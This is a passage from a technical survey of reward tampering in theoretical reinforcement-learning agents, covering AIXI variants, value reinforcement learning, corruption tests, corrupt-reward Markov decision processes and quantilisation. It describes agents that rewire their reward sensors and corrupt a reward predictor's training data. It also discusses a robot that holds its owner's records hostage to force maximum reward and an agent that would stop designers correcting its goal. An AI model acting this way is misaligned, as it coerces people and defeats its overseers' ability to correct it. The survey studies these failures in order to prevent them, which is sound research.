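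Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, which may require it to detect and avoid gliders. The utility function need not be represented in the square. It could also cover the whole grid, for instance by counting all the cells that are on.

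Orseau and Ring also observe that when the environment contains the agent's code, no reward agent can match or beat every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any program, there is an environment that detects it and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving all others a reward of 1.

An agent that reasons about its own future versions risks circular reasoning. Orseau and Ring avoid this by ranking programs from the outside, so the best program deals with self-reference only as far as that is useful. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined the problem from the agent's side in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. According to MIRI's summary in *New paper* (2014), naive approaches in one model based on formal logic can lead a self-modifying agent to put off an important task forever. Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper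 on embeddedness failures, grant that the space-time model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### Giving AIXI a model of itself

Other proposals keep AIXI's loop of actions and percepts but change what the agent believes about its own actions, which AIXI treats as inputs from outside the world. The most direct alternative is to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts with a single universal distribution, as if one program had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that plans with these predictions "joint AIXI". It treats its own actions as evidence, giving more weight to hypotheses that predicted them.

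Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter test it on perhaps the simplest environment, in which each percept is a copy of the action before it. They show that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably certain that the next percept will be a copy. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts shrinks to zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI gives it stays above a fixed positive level. This happens because no computer can generate these action sequences, so they fall outside the agent's hypotheses.

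The agent does eventually learn to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes, if it rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to environments with randomness. Their negative result is also limited, because an adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

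They regard "reflective AIXI", developed at MIRI, as a neat solution. This agent considers environments that can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the same oracle. The agent can be described in the same terms as its environments, so its own behaviour is among its hypotheses. A computation that keeps revising its answers can approximate a suitable oracle. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

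Self-AIXI, an agent proposed by Elliot Catt and colleagues in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it. It keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is running. It picks the action with the highest predicted value, assuming it will then behave as predicted. As its predictions come to include its own improvements, its behaviour should approach AIXI's. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the original proof relies on unjustified assumptions. It obtains a version of the result without those assumptions by having the agent occasionally act at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) instead uses reflective oracles to include Self-AIXI's own policy among those it considers.

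*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines these ideas. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Unlike Self-AIXI, such an agent can learn about its environment from its own choices. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent's own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so it may cooperate where AIXI would defect. As an alternative to the reflective oracle, the paper introduces a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor.

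### Whether these changes affect the incentive

A better model of itself would remove an agent's incentive to control its reward only if it also changed what the agent maximises.

| Design | What is new | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | one prediction for actions and percepts | reward received |
| Reflective AIXI | hypotheses that include agents like itself | reward received |
| Self-AIXI | beliefs about its own policy | reward received |
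| Embedded universal agents | beliefs about universes that contain the agent | reward received |
| AIXI with a general utility function | any continuous utility function | a function of its actions and percepts |
| Space-time embedded agent | the environment computes the agent | whatever the designers choose |

Joint AIXI, reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and the embedded universal agents still have an incentive to tamper with their reward. A hypothesis in which the robot rewires its sensor and then receives +1 forever is as attractive to them as it is to AIXI. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI reaches the same optimal value as AIXI under suitable assumptions, so it must learn to tamper wherever the optimum requires it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that act as if their choices decided which universe they live in and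 that favour universes with high reward, which include those where the agent has taken over its reward channel. The framework doesn't cover threats to the agent's code. Its formal requirements leave out policies that the agent or the environment can modify, and its closing discussion lists safe self-modification as an open problem.

An embedded agent's changed beliefs can still change its behaviour. It may treat departing from its usual policy as evidence that it is in a low-reward universe, and so never test whether it can control its reward channel. By contrast, Self-AIXI's random actions make it more likely to find an opportunity to control the channel.

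The general version of AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance* changes the objective. Wyeth and Hutter propose it partly because a reward maximiser would arguably seek power at its creators' expense. But its utility still depends on the history of actions and percepts, so forged inputs could satisfy it, as they do for the goal-seeking agent. Only the space-time model allows the utility function u to apply directly to the world. If u counts the live cells in the grid, a program gains nothing by feeding itself false inputs. But if u reads a reward counter in the agent's own memory, the best program fills the counter and protects it. The model permits both utility functions, so the designers still have to choose u.

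## Value reinforcement learning: treating reward as evidence

A reward agent is easy to instruct but has an incentive to tamper with its reward. A utility agent has no such incentive, but its utility function is hard to specify. Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to combine the advantages of both in value reinforcement learning, where the agent treats its reward as evidence about which utility function its designers have in mind and tries to score well on that function.

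Value reinforcement learning belongs to a wider family of proposals called value learning, in which an agent starts out unsure what is valuable and learns from experience. Such an agent can influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent whose current values lead it to avoid asking a question, or to word it so that it gets the answer those values favour. Removing the current values would not solve the problem, because an agent without any motivation would have no reason to learn.

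### Two beliefs about the reward

The model keeps the single action and single reward of the chess example. The action leads to a state s, which has two parts. The inner state covers the chessboard and the rest of the world, and the delusion function d_s describes what has happened to the reward signal. The judge has a true utility function u\*, which the agent doesn't know. The judge's inner reward ř is the true utility of the state, and the observed reward r is what the delusion function makes of it:

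$$\check r=u^*(s),\qquad r=d_s(\check r)$$

An intact sensor leaves ř unchanged, and the rewired one replaces it with +1. The function d_s is in effect a delusion box that acts only on the reward.

The agent holds two separate beliefs. B is its model of what will happen, and includes the probability B(r | s) of observing reward r in state s. A competent agent knows what a rewired sensor does, so in that state B(+1 | s) = 1. C is its belief about what is valuable. It gives each candidate utility function u a prior probability C(u), which implies a probability for each reward that the judge might issue:

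$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u}C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u),\qquad C(r\mid s,u)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }u(s)=r\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that assign state s the value r. If there are three possible rewards and the agent has no information about which positions count as wins, C(+1 | s) may be 1/3 in a state where B(+1 | s) is 1. B predicts the reward the agent receives and C predicts the reward the judge issues, so a gap between them indicates tampering.

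Once the agent has observed r in state s, it updates C by Bayes' rule:

$$C(u\mid s,r)=\begin{cases}C(u)/C(r\mid s)&\text{if }u(s)=r\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The update rules out every utility function that assigns s a value other than r. It treats the observed reward as if it were the inner reward, although only the inner reward is reliable evidence. Everitt and Hutter justify this by arguing that the finished agent will have no reason to make the two differ.

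### Why learning alone changes nothing

The value of an action is the expected utility of the state it leads to, judged by the beliefs the agent will hold after seeing the reward:

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

The online post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates why the agent has to use its later beliefs. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work, and it can find out which at a small loss of utility. Under the drone's current utility function, both destinations are equally good, so finding out has no benefit. It has a benefit only if the drone evaluates the delivery using the beliefs it will have by then.

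But this way of scoring also lets the agent profit from forged evidence. After the update, only utility functions with u(s) = r have any probability left. They all assign the state the value r, so their average is r too:

$$\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)=r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,r$$

The right-hand side is the value function of the reward agent. Unless the designers restrict its choices, an agent that learns values this way is therefore just as prone to wireheading. (The equality requires that at least one candidate utility function could have produced the reward. Otherwise Bayes' rule divides by zero.)

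Everitt and Hutter work through a small case. The agent can bring about a neutral position or lose the game, and it can set the delusion function however it likes. It considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, the true one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

Under u₂, the judge wants the agent to lose, so a lost game is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both functions. If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at +1, the update eliminates u₁, which assigns −1 to a loss, and the probability of u₂ rises to 1. The agent then values the loss at +1, so it prefers to lose on purpose and fix the sensor.

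Other kinds of evidence carry the same risk. An inverse reinforcement learning agent infers what people want from what they do, and an agent in one form of apprenticeship learning asks people what it should do. Either agent could manipulate its data so that the data indicate a goal that is easier to satisfy.

### The constraint and the theorem

The remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may choose. Everitt and Hutter call an action a consistency-preserving if, for every reward r and every state s with B(s | a) > 0,

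$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The two beliefs must agree about the reward in every state the action might lead to. Among the actions that meet this condition, the agent takes the one with the highest V. To enforce this consistency rule, the designers only need to query the agent for probabilities. Ideally, the rule would forbid actions that change the delusion function, but the designers would then have to locate that function within the agent's representation of the world, which they may be unable to read.

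The proof that this removes the incentive is short. Take a consistency-preserving action, a state s it may lead to, and any utility function u. Before the reward arrives, the probability the agent expects to give u afterwards is

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=B(u(s)\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)}{C(u(s)\mid s)}=C(u)$$

The first step applies Bayes' rule. Any reward other than u(s) would rule out u, so only one term of the sum remains. In the second step, B(u(s) | s) and C(u(s) | s) cancel because the action is consistency-preserving.

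The agent therefore cannot expect the action to make any utility function more or less probable. This condition is closely related to Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, because the reward it receives can change its beliefs. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, a person's decision to look in the fridge should not change their belief about whether there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should. Tampering would be like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

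The theorem follows by substituting this result into the value function. Since u(s) doesn't depend on the reward, the sum over rewards can be moved inside:

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u\Big[\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\Big]u(s)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer affects how the agent chooses among the permitted actions. The agent chooses like a utility agent whose utility function is the average of all the candidates, weighted by their prior probabilities.

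The earlier equality still holds, so the value of a permitted action also equals the reward the agent expects from it. The design is therefore equivalent to a reward agent with fewer actions to choose from. The second belief, C, comes from learning about utility functions, and the comparison with C removes actions whose expected reward differs from their expected utility.

One could also build an agent that maximises the weighted average directly. But over several steps, the agent would have to update the weights as rewards came in, or it would never learn. Each version would then have a slightly different goal from the next, and so a reason to stop its successor from learning. In the extreme case, the agent would remove its own ability to learn. Everitt and Hutter's agent avoids this conflict because it evaluates its actions by its future beliefs from the start.

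### A mistake in the worked example

Applied to the chess case, the constraint gives the following results.

| Outcome and sensor | Reward predicted by B | Reward predicted by C | Permitted? | Value without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, intact | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Lost, intact | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | yes | −1/3 |
| Lost, fixed at +1 | +1 | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | no | 1 |
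| Lost, fixed at 0 | 0 | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | no | undefined |
| Lost, signs swapped | +1 (2/3) or −1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | no | 1/3 |

The agent avoids losing because it values the neutral position at 0 and an honest loss at −1/3. Everitt and Hutter reach the same conclusion, but the last two rows of the table contradict their claim that fixing the reward at 0 and swapping its sign are both consistency-preserving, whether or not the agent loses. The claim is correct for the neutral position, since the judge issues 0 under either utility function and both delusions leave 0 unchanged, but it is wrong for the lost game. There, a reward of 0 has zero probability under C but is certain when the sensor is fixed at 0. With the signs swapped, a reward of +1 has probability 2/3 under B but 1/3 under C.

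The sign swap has a value of +1/3. The paper gives −1/3 because it applies the theorem to an action that doesn't meet the theorem's condition. If the constraint allowed the swap, the agent would choose to lose and swap the signs, because 1/3 is more than the 0 it gets for a neutral position. The definition rules out the swap, so the theorem is unaffected.

The sign swap does pass if the two utility functions are equally probable. In a lost game, the agent then expects +1 and −1 with equal probability, whether or not it swaps the signs. If it swaps them, the judge issues −1, the agent receives +1, and it concludes that the judge wants it to lose. Every permitted option is worth 0, so the agent has no incentive to swap the signs, as the theorem guarantees, but also no incentive to avoid swapping them.

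Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could delude itself through a permitted action, but consider this implausible. They argue that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent with nothing to gain would not make. They add that altering a signal can never make it more informative, and expect the agent to prefer better information. The second argument doesn't cover the sign swap, which destroys no information. The swap misleads the agent because the agent updates as if the reward had not been altered.

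### The toy experiment

To test the theory, Everitt and Hutter built a model with 20 states, one for each pairing of five inner states with four delusion functions. One delusion function leaves the reward unchanged, one reverses its sign, one always returns −3 and one always returns 3. The possible rewards are the integers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions are constants, straight lines, waves and combinations of these, and the simpler ones have a higher prior probability. An agent acts by choosing which state to be in.

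The reward agent always chose a state where the reward reads 3. The constrained agent first had to work out C. The researchers told it that two states were free of delusion, and it used its reward predictions for those states to recover the probabilities of all ten utility functions to high precision. It then chose only from actions that passed the consistency test, which under most settings led only to states with an intact reward. Even sign reversal usually failed the test, which Everitt and Hutter attribute to asymmetries in the prior. This fits the chess example, where the swap passes only if the two functions are equally probable.

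The experiment confirms that the calculation works when its inputs are right, but it gives little evidence about how an agent would get those inputs. The researchers built B from a correct description of all four delusions, so the agent never had to discover what any of them did.

### What the theorem needs

The theorem requires B and C to agree wherever the reward is intact, and the paper's appendix considers two ways to ensure this. The first is to derive C from B, as in the experiment. Each state known to be free of delusion supplies one equation per possible reward, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the utility functions. With seven rewards and ten functions, two well-chosen states are enough. In general, the number of known states must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of rewards, so a million functions and seven rewards would require about 143,000.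 The designers could find such states by running or simulating the agent where they are sure it isn't deluding itself. It is an open question whether the method extends to infinitely many utility functions, which a universal agent would presumably consider.

The other way is to start from C and add a description of how each state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter fear that it will be too hard to write. They also observe that if designers had this description, they would hardly need the constraint, because the agent could maximise the inner reward directly.

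The constraint is very strict because it applies to every state with nonzero probability, however small. If the agent believes that every action carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a short circuit that leaves the sensor stuck at +1, then no action satisfies the constraint, because B and C disagree about the reward in that state. The paper assumes that at least one action satisfies it. Universal agents give some weight to every computable possibility, so they would normally have no such action.

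The paper leaves open whether it is enough for B and C to agree approximately, or on average over the states an action may lead to. For a single action, this seems to be enough. The difference between expected reward and expected utility is the sum, over all rewards, of each reward times the average gap between B and C. If the rewards are −1, 0 and +1 and no average gap exceeds 0.01, tampering can add at most 0.02 to what a reward-maximising agent expects, so the short circuit would no longer matter. But this bound covers only the action's value, and the agent could still draw wrong conclusions from a distorted reward.

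The theorem also assumes that the reward stays intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. This excludes accidental sensor failures and tampering by other people. The assumption also matters for learning, because the agent takes every reward at face value. If an agent damages its sensor without foreseeing the effect, B and C still agree beforehand, so the agent may still take the action. The theorem also gives no protection if a candidate utility function assigns value to the delusion itself.

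Finally, the model treats the inner reward as the true utility of the state, which assumes that the judge is never mistaken, bribed or threatened. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describes a household robot whose owner rewards it by remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint, and the signal is encrypted. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. The consistency test could in principle catch this too, because it only compares the predictions of B and C, regardless of whether the distortion affects a wire or a person. B would predict the maximum reward, while C would not if the agent had learned C in situations without threats.

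### From one action to many

The 2016 theorem covers one action and one reward. In the 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter extend the idea to agents that act and learn over many steps. They separate the agent from a reward predictor, a component that learns a reward function from data people provide, such as rewards, demonstrations or statements of preference. The agent plans for outcomes that the predictor would score highly.

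An agent of this kind may want to corrupt the predictor's data, and the report distinguishes direct and indirect incentives to do so. Slides by Everitt (2018), *Block 3*, give an example of each. If crowdworkers train the predictor, the agent might register its own worker account and use it to train the predictor to give higher rewards. This incentive is direct because the agent wants the false data for their effect on the predictor. In the example of an indirect incentive, you meet people who believe you are the Messiah reborn. You enjoy feeling important, so you keep seeking their company, which corrupts your values further the longer you stay. You went for the company, and the change in your values was a side effect that made you return.

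The successor to the consistency constraint is a corruption test aimed at the direct incentive. Let ξ be the agent's own beliefs and ξ̂ the predictor's. A policy π passes if, for every possible reward function R,

$$\hat\xi(R\mid\text{past})=\sum_{\text{future}}\xi(\text{future}\mid\text{past},\pi)\;\hat\xi(R\mid\text{past and future})$$

The left side is the probability the predictor gives R now, and the right side is the probability the agent expects the predictor to give R later. An agent that planned to feed the predictor false data would expect it to shift probability towards a reward function that always gives the maximum reward, so the agent's policy would fail this condition.

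Everitt and Hutter prove that the test removes the direct incentive, in the sense that the agent is indifferent between two policies that pass the test if they produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities and differ only in the data that reach the predictor. But the proof uses a stricter condition than the test in the main text. It requires the predictor's expected belief to stay the same for each possible sequence of actions and observations, not just on average over all of them. An observation that lets the agent guess what the people will say next can violate this condition.

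The report also raises the concern that the test may reject every policy. Suppose the agent already knows that the judge wants it to win, while the predictor gives this a probability of only 2/3. The agent can foresee that honest feedback will raise that probability towards 1. The expected belief then differs from the current one, so the test rejects honest feedback as if it were manipulation. A policy that teaches the predictor nothing would pass. The report suggests comparing the expected belief with what it would be under some default policy, an idea it credits to Stuart Armstrong, Pedro Ortega and Jan Leike. This helps somewhat, but someone has to choose the default.

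### The alternatives to the test

The report presents the corruption test as one of four ways to remove the direct incentive. The four ways differ in which data the predictor uses to score a plan.

| Design | Data used to score a plan | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | only data received so far | the agent's goal changes with each new piece of data |
| Integrated Bayesian | past and expected future data, with one set of beliefs for the agent and the predictor | often too costly to compute |
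| Corruption test | past and expected future data, for plans that pass | both components must reason by Bayes' rule, and perhaps no plan passes |
| Counterfactual | data that a default policy would have produced | extra computation, and the agent cannot seek out the data it needs |

The stationary design is the simplest, but it makes the agent inconsistent over time. In an example from Everitt's slides, a predictor has learned that money is good, so the agent plans a bank robbery, buys a gun and books a taxi. Then its designers teach the predictor that robbery is wrong, and the agent sells the gun and cancels the taxi. If the agent had foreseen this correction and wanted to protect its current goal, it would have tried to stop the designers. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend this design only for agents that ignore the possibility that their goals will change.

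The counterfactual design avoids the problem by scoring plans with data the agent cannot influence. Another online post, *Reward function learning the value function*, describes the same contrast in terms of lists. An agent that looks up what is right on a read-only list cannot influence the answer, but it can if the list is writable or if it has to ask its programmer. A read-only list may become writable once the agent is powerful enough. According to the post, many learning processes that depend on human feedback are hard to make safe from manipulation.

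The integrated Bayesian design needs no test because the agent and the predictor share one set of beliefs. By the laws of probability, the probability the agent expects to assign to a reward function later then equals the probability it assigns now, whatever it plans to do. In the 2016 design, the two sets of beliefs could disagree because C treated the reward as accurate while B allowed for tampering. A single set of beliefs would have to include a model of how data become corrupted, and Everitt and Hutter had feared that a similar description would be too hard to write.

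The corruption test soon disappeared from the proposals. The report is dated 22 June 2018, and Everitt's slides from 10 July compared the stationary, Bayesian and counterfactual designs but left out the test without giving a reason. According to a note on the report, a 2019 paper supersedes it. That paper became Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering, which uses causal influence diagrams to analyse the agent's incentives and includes a design that learns the intended reward directly.

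None of the four designs guarantees that the agent learns the right reward function, because an agent with no incentive to corrupt its data can still learn from data that are already corrupt. Everitt's doctoral thesis, also from 2018, argues that uncertainty about the true utility function does not protect an agent from this. Everitt and Hutter consider the problem worst when the data consist only of a reward signal, as in the 2016 proposal. The agent may then be unable to distinguish a truly good state from one that merely produces a high reward through corruption, and may come to prefer the corrupted state without having planned to deceive itself.

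## What an agent can learn when its rewards may be corrupted

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study how much an agent can learn from rewards that may already be corrupt in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They replace the universal agent's infinite list of programs with a finite world and judge an agent by its worst possible result there.

### True and observed reward

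Their starting point is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state, here between 0 and 1. A corrupt-reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function C for each state s, which turns the true reward Ṙ into the reward R̂ that the agent observes:

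$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Suppose a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged everywhere else. The same notation covers a hijacked reward channel, a bug in the scoring program and a badly chosen reward. As an example of a badly chosen reward, one program learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The model therefore does not distinguish tampering from other reward hacking.

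It also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption in a given state never changes. A delusion box that falsifies all the agent's observations doesn't fit these assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues leave that case open.

Regret measures an agent's performance in a given world. It is the true reward that the best policy for that world would collect, minus the true reward the agent can expect to collect. The agent knows only that its world belongs to some class of worlds, and its worst-case regret is its highest regret in any world of that class. Regret per step ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

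### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the class 𝓜 contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then every policy π satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi')$$

In other words, no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. A state with true reward r in the original world has true reward 1 − r in the mirror world, and the mirror world's corruption function undoes this reversal before applying the original corruption. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

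Let G_max and G_min be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original world. The best policy for the mirror world collects t − G_min. The agent's regret is G_max − G in the original world and G − G_min in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to G_max − G_min, so the larger is at least half of that. Applying this to the world with the largest difference between G_max and G_min proves the theorem.

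Two states are enough to show the effect. The robot is either in the kitchen, where its sensor reads 0, or in the shower, where the sensor reads 1.

| World | True reward in the kitchen | True reward in the shower | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | accurate |
| B | 1 | 0 | reports the opposite |

The robot gets the same readings in both worlds at every step, so watching for longer doesn't help it tell them apart. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower, its average regret is 1 − p in world A and p in world B. The lowest worst-case regret it can achieve is ½, by tossing a coin. Always choosing the shower and always avoiding it both have a worst-case regret of 1.

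This symmetry limits what the theorem implies about tampering. The theorem applies to any policy, even one that acts at random, whatever the agent maximises. It shows that an agent cannot detect corruption from its rewards alone, but not that an agent will seek corruption out. It also does not show that corruption is likely, because a worst-case measure gives as much weight to a sensor that reports the opposite of the truth as to an accurate one.

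Predicting that the agent will tamper requires further assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, assumes that a rewiring action fixes all future rewards at a value higher than any genuine reward. An agent that maximises expected reward then rewires whenever it can. As in Africa and Ting's result, the incentive comes from the assumption that tampering yields more reward than doing the task as intended.

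### Why treating reward as evidence may not help

Everitt and colleagues next make the problem easier by assuming that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that valuable states are common. The last assumption means that, for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states therefore have a true reward of ½ or more.

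An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule can maximise either the observed reward or the true reward. In the second case, it uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, much like the agent in value reinforcement learning. Both kinds of agent can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99, even if only two of them are corrupt.

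After visiting every state, the second agent settles on the one that looks most promising given its prior and the readings. But the class also contains a world with the same readings in which this state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest reading has the highest. The agent cannot tell which of these worlds it is in. This is again a worst case, which arises when the agent's prior is misleading. By definition, no other agent has a higher expected true reward under that prior.

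### Judging a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward for showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor doesn't work. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets an agent in one state receive a report about another. The robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether showering is a good idea.

They assume that a corrupt state can falsify any report the agent receives there, while every other state gives only true reports. Some states may be known to be safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward function if every state meets at least one of two conditions:

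- The agent can receive a report about it in a safe state.
- The agent can receive reports about it in more than 2q different states.

Under the second condition, at most q reports are false and at least q + 1 are true, so the majority is right. The average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward then approaches zero.

In the two-state example, let q be 1. Readings of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower rule out only the possibility that the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. Now suppose that the robot hears in both places that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. At least one of the two places is reliable, so this must be true. The robot can conclude this only because the reports happened to agree. Two sources are not more than 2q, so if the reports had conflicted, it could not have told which was false.

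The theorem guarantees only that learning takes a finite time. Its proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and for a five-by-five grid with five actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A sensible agent would presumably need far fewer.

The assumption about where errors come from is a more serious limitation. It suits a faulty sensor, which fails in certain places whatever it is reporting on. But if the people giving the reports are wrong about showers, the robot will get the same wrong report everywhere, and a majority vote will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of human judgement need different assumptions. They expect decoupled feedback to work best for agents that learn values from stories or from careful evaluations in a laboratory. They are less confident about agents that infer what a person wants by watching that person, because such an agent learns mainly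 about states close to its current one. If it misreads the person's actions in one state, it may have no other evidence to correct the error.

In a more recent model, the monitored Markov decision process, the reward may be hidden from the agent rather than corrupted. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room, so that the agent no longer sees any rewards although its task stays the same. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem unsolvable if no single policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart. The kitchen and the shower pose the same difficulty, except that there the agent sees a false reward instead of none.

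Another approach limits how often corruption occurs. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that chance determines whether each reward is genuine or chosen by an adversary. An agent that keeps returning to a state will therefore see some genuine rewards there, whereas the robot's shower gives a false reading every time.

### Choosing at random among good options

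For agents that receive nothing but a reward, Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. An agent that always seeks the highest observed reward will end up in a corrupt state if corruption produces the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent instead visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

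Suppose there are n states. Because valuable states are common, the authors take the list to contain at least (1 − δ)n of them. In the worst case, q of these are corrupt and worth nothing, and the others are worth exactly δ. The expected true reward per step is then at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right)$$

A high threshold raises the value of the honest states but shortens the list, so a corrupt state makes up a larger part of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives

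$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

The bound is 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.75 if a quarter are. Both Bayesian agents could have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

The method depends on corrupt states being much rarer than good ones. In the boat race, the circling strategy scored only about 20% more than a winning one, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilising agent could give up 20% of the score and choose among many ways of winning. The assumption fails if corruption produces enormous rewards. The blue square in Aslanides's maze gave a reward of about 10¹⁶, so if rewards were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, every uncorrupted reward would be almost 0 and only the blue square would pass a threshold such as ½.

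An experiment compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, on a grid with 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column is my calculation for an agent that picks one of the goal tiles or the corrupt tile with equal probability and stays there.

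| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The empty tiles are worth only 0.1, so all three thresholds select the same tiles, and the agent as defined should do equally well at each. It roughly does with two or four goal tiles, but with one goal tile the true reward falls sharply as the threshold rises. The program must therefore have departed from the definition in some way. Even so, the quantilising agent beat Q-learning in every setting.

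Taylor's original version starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as human demonstrations, and picks at random from those that score best. As Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, an agent that picks from the top 10% is guaranteed to take no action more than ten times as often as the demonstrators do. If they cause a disaster once in a million tries, the agent causes one at most once in 100,000. This guarantee is useful only if the score can't greatly underrate an action. Otherwise, plain imitation or plain maximisation offers a better guarantee.

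Carey tested the method on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Quantilising agents beat the score-maximising agents on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied. Another drawback, according to *MONA* (2025), is that it is hard to say what counts as "good enough".

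A similar problem arises when a language model writes n answers and a reward model, a program trained to score answers, picks the best. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), if the reward model is also the judge, the chosen answer beats an ordinary one with probability n/(n+1), or 99% for n = 99. But regret measured by true quality can grow with the square root of n, because a larger set includes more answers that the reward model overrates. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that a softer, partly random choice can do better under some conditions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that pessimism about the scores can also help.

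### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) turned the corrupt-reward model into a test for agents that learn with neural networks. Their paper, *REALab*, describes a simulated 3D world with no protected reward channel. The agent reads each reward from the distance between a pair of blocks, which it can also push or carry. Moving one block falsifies a single reading, while moving the other falsifies all later ones.

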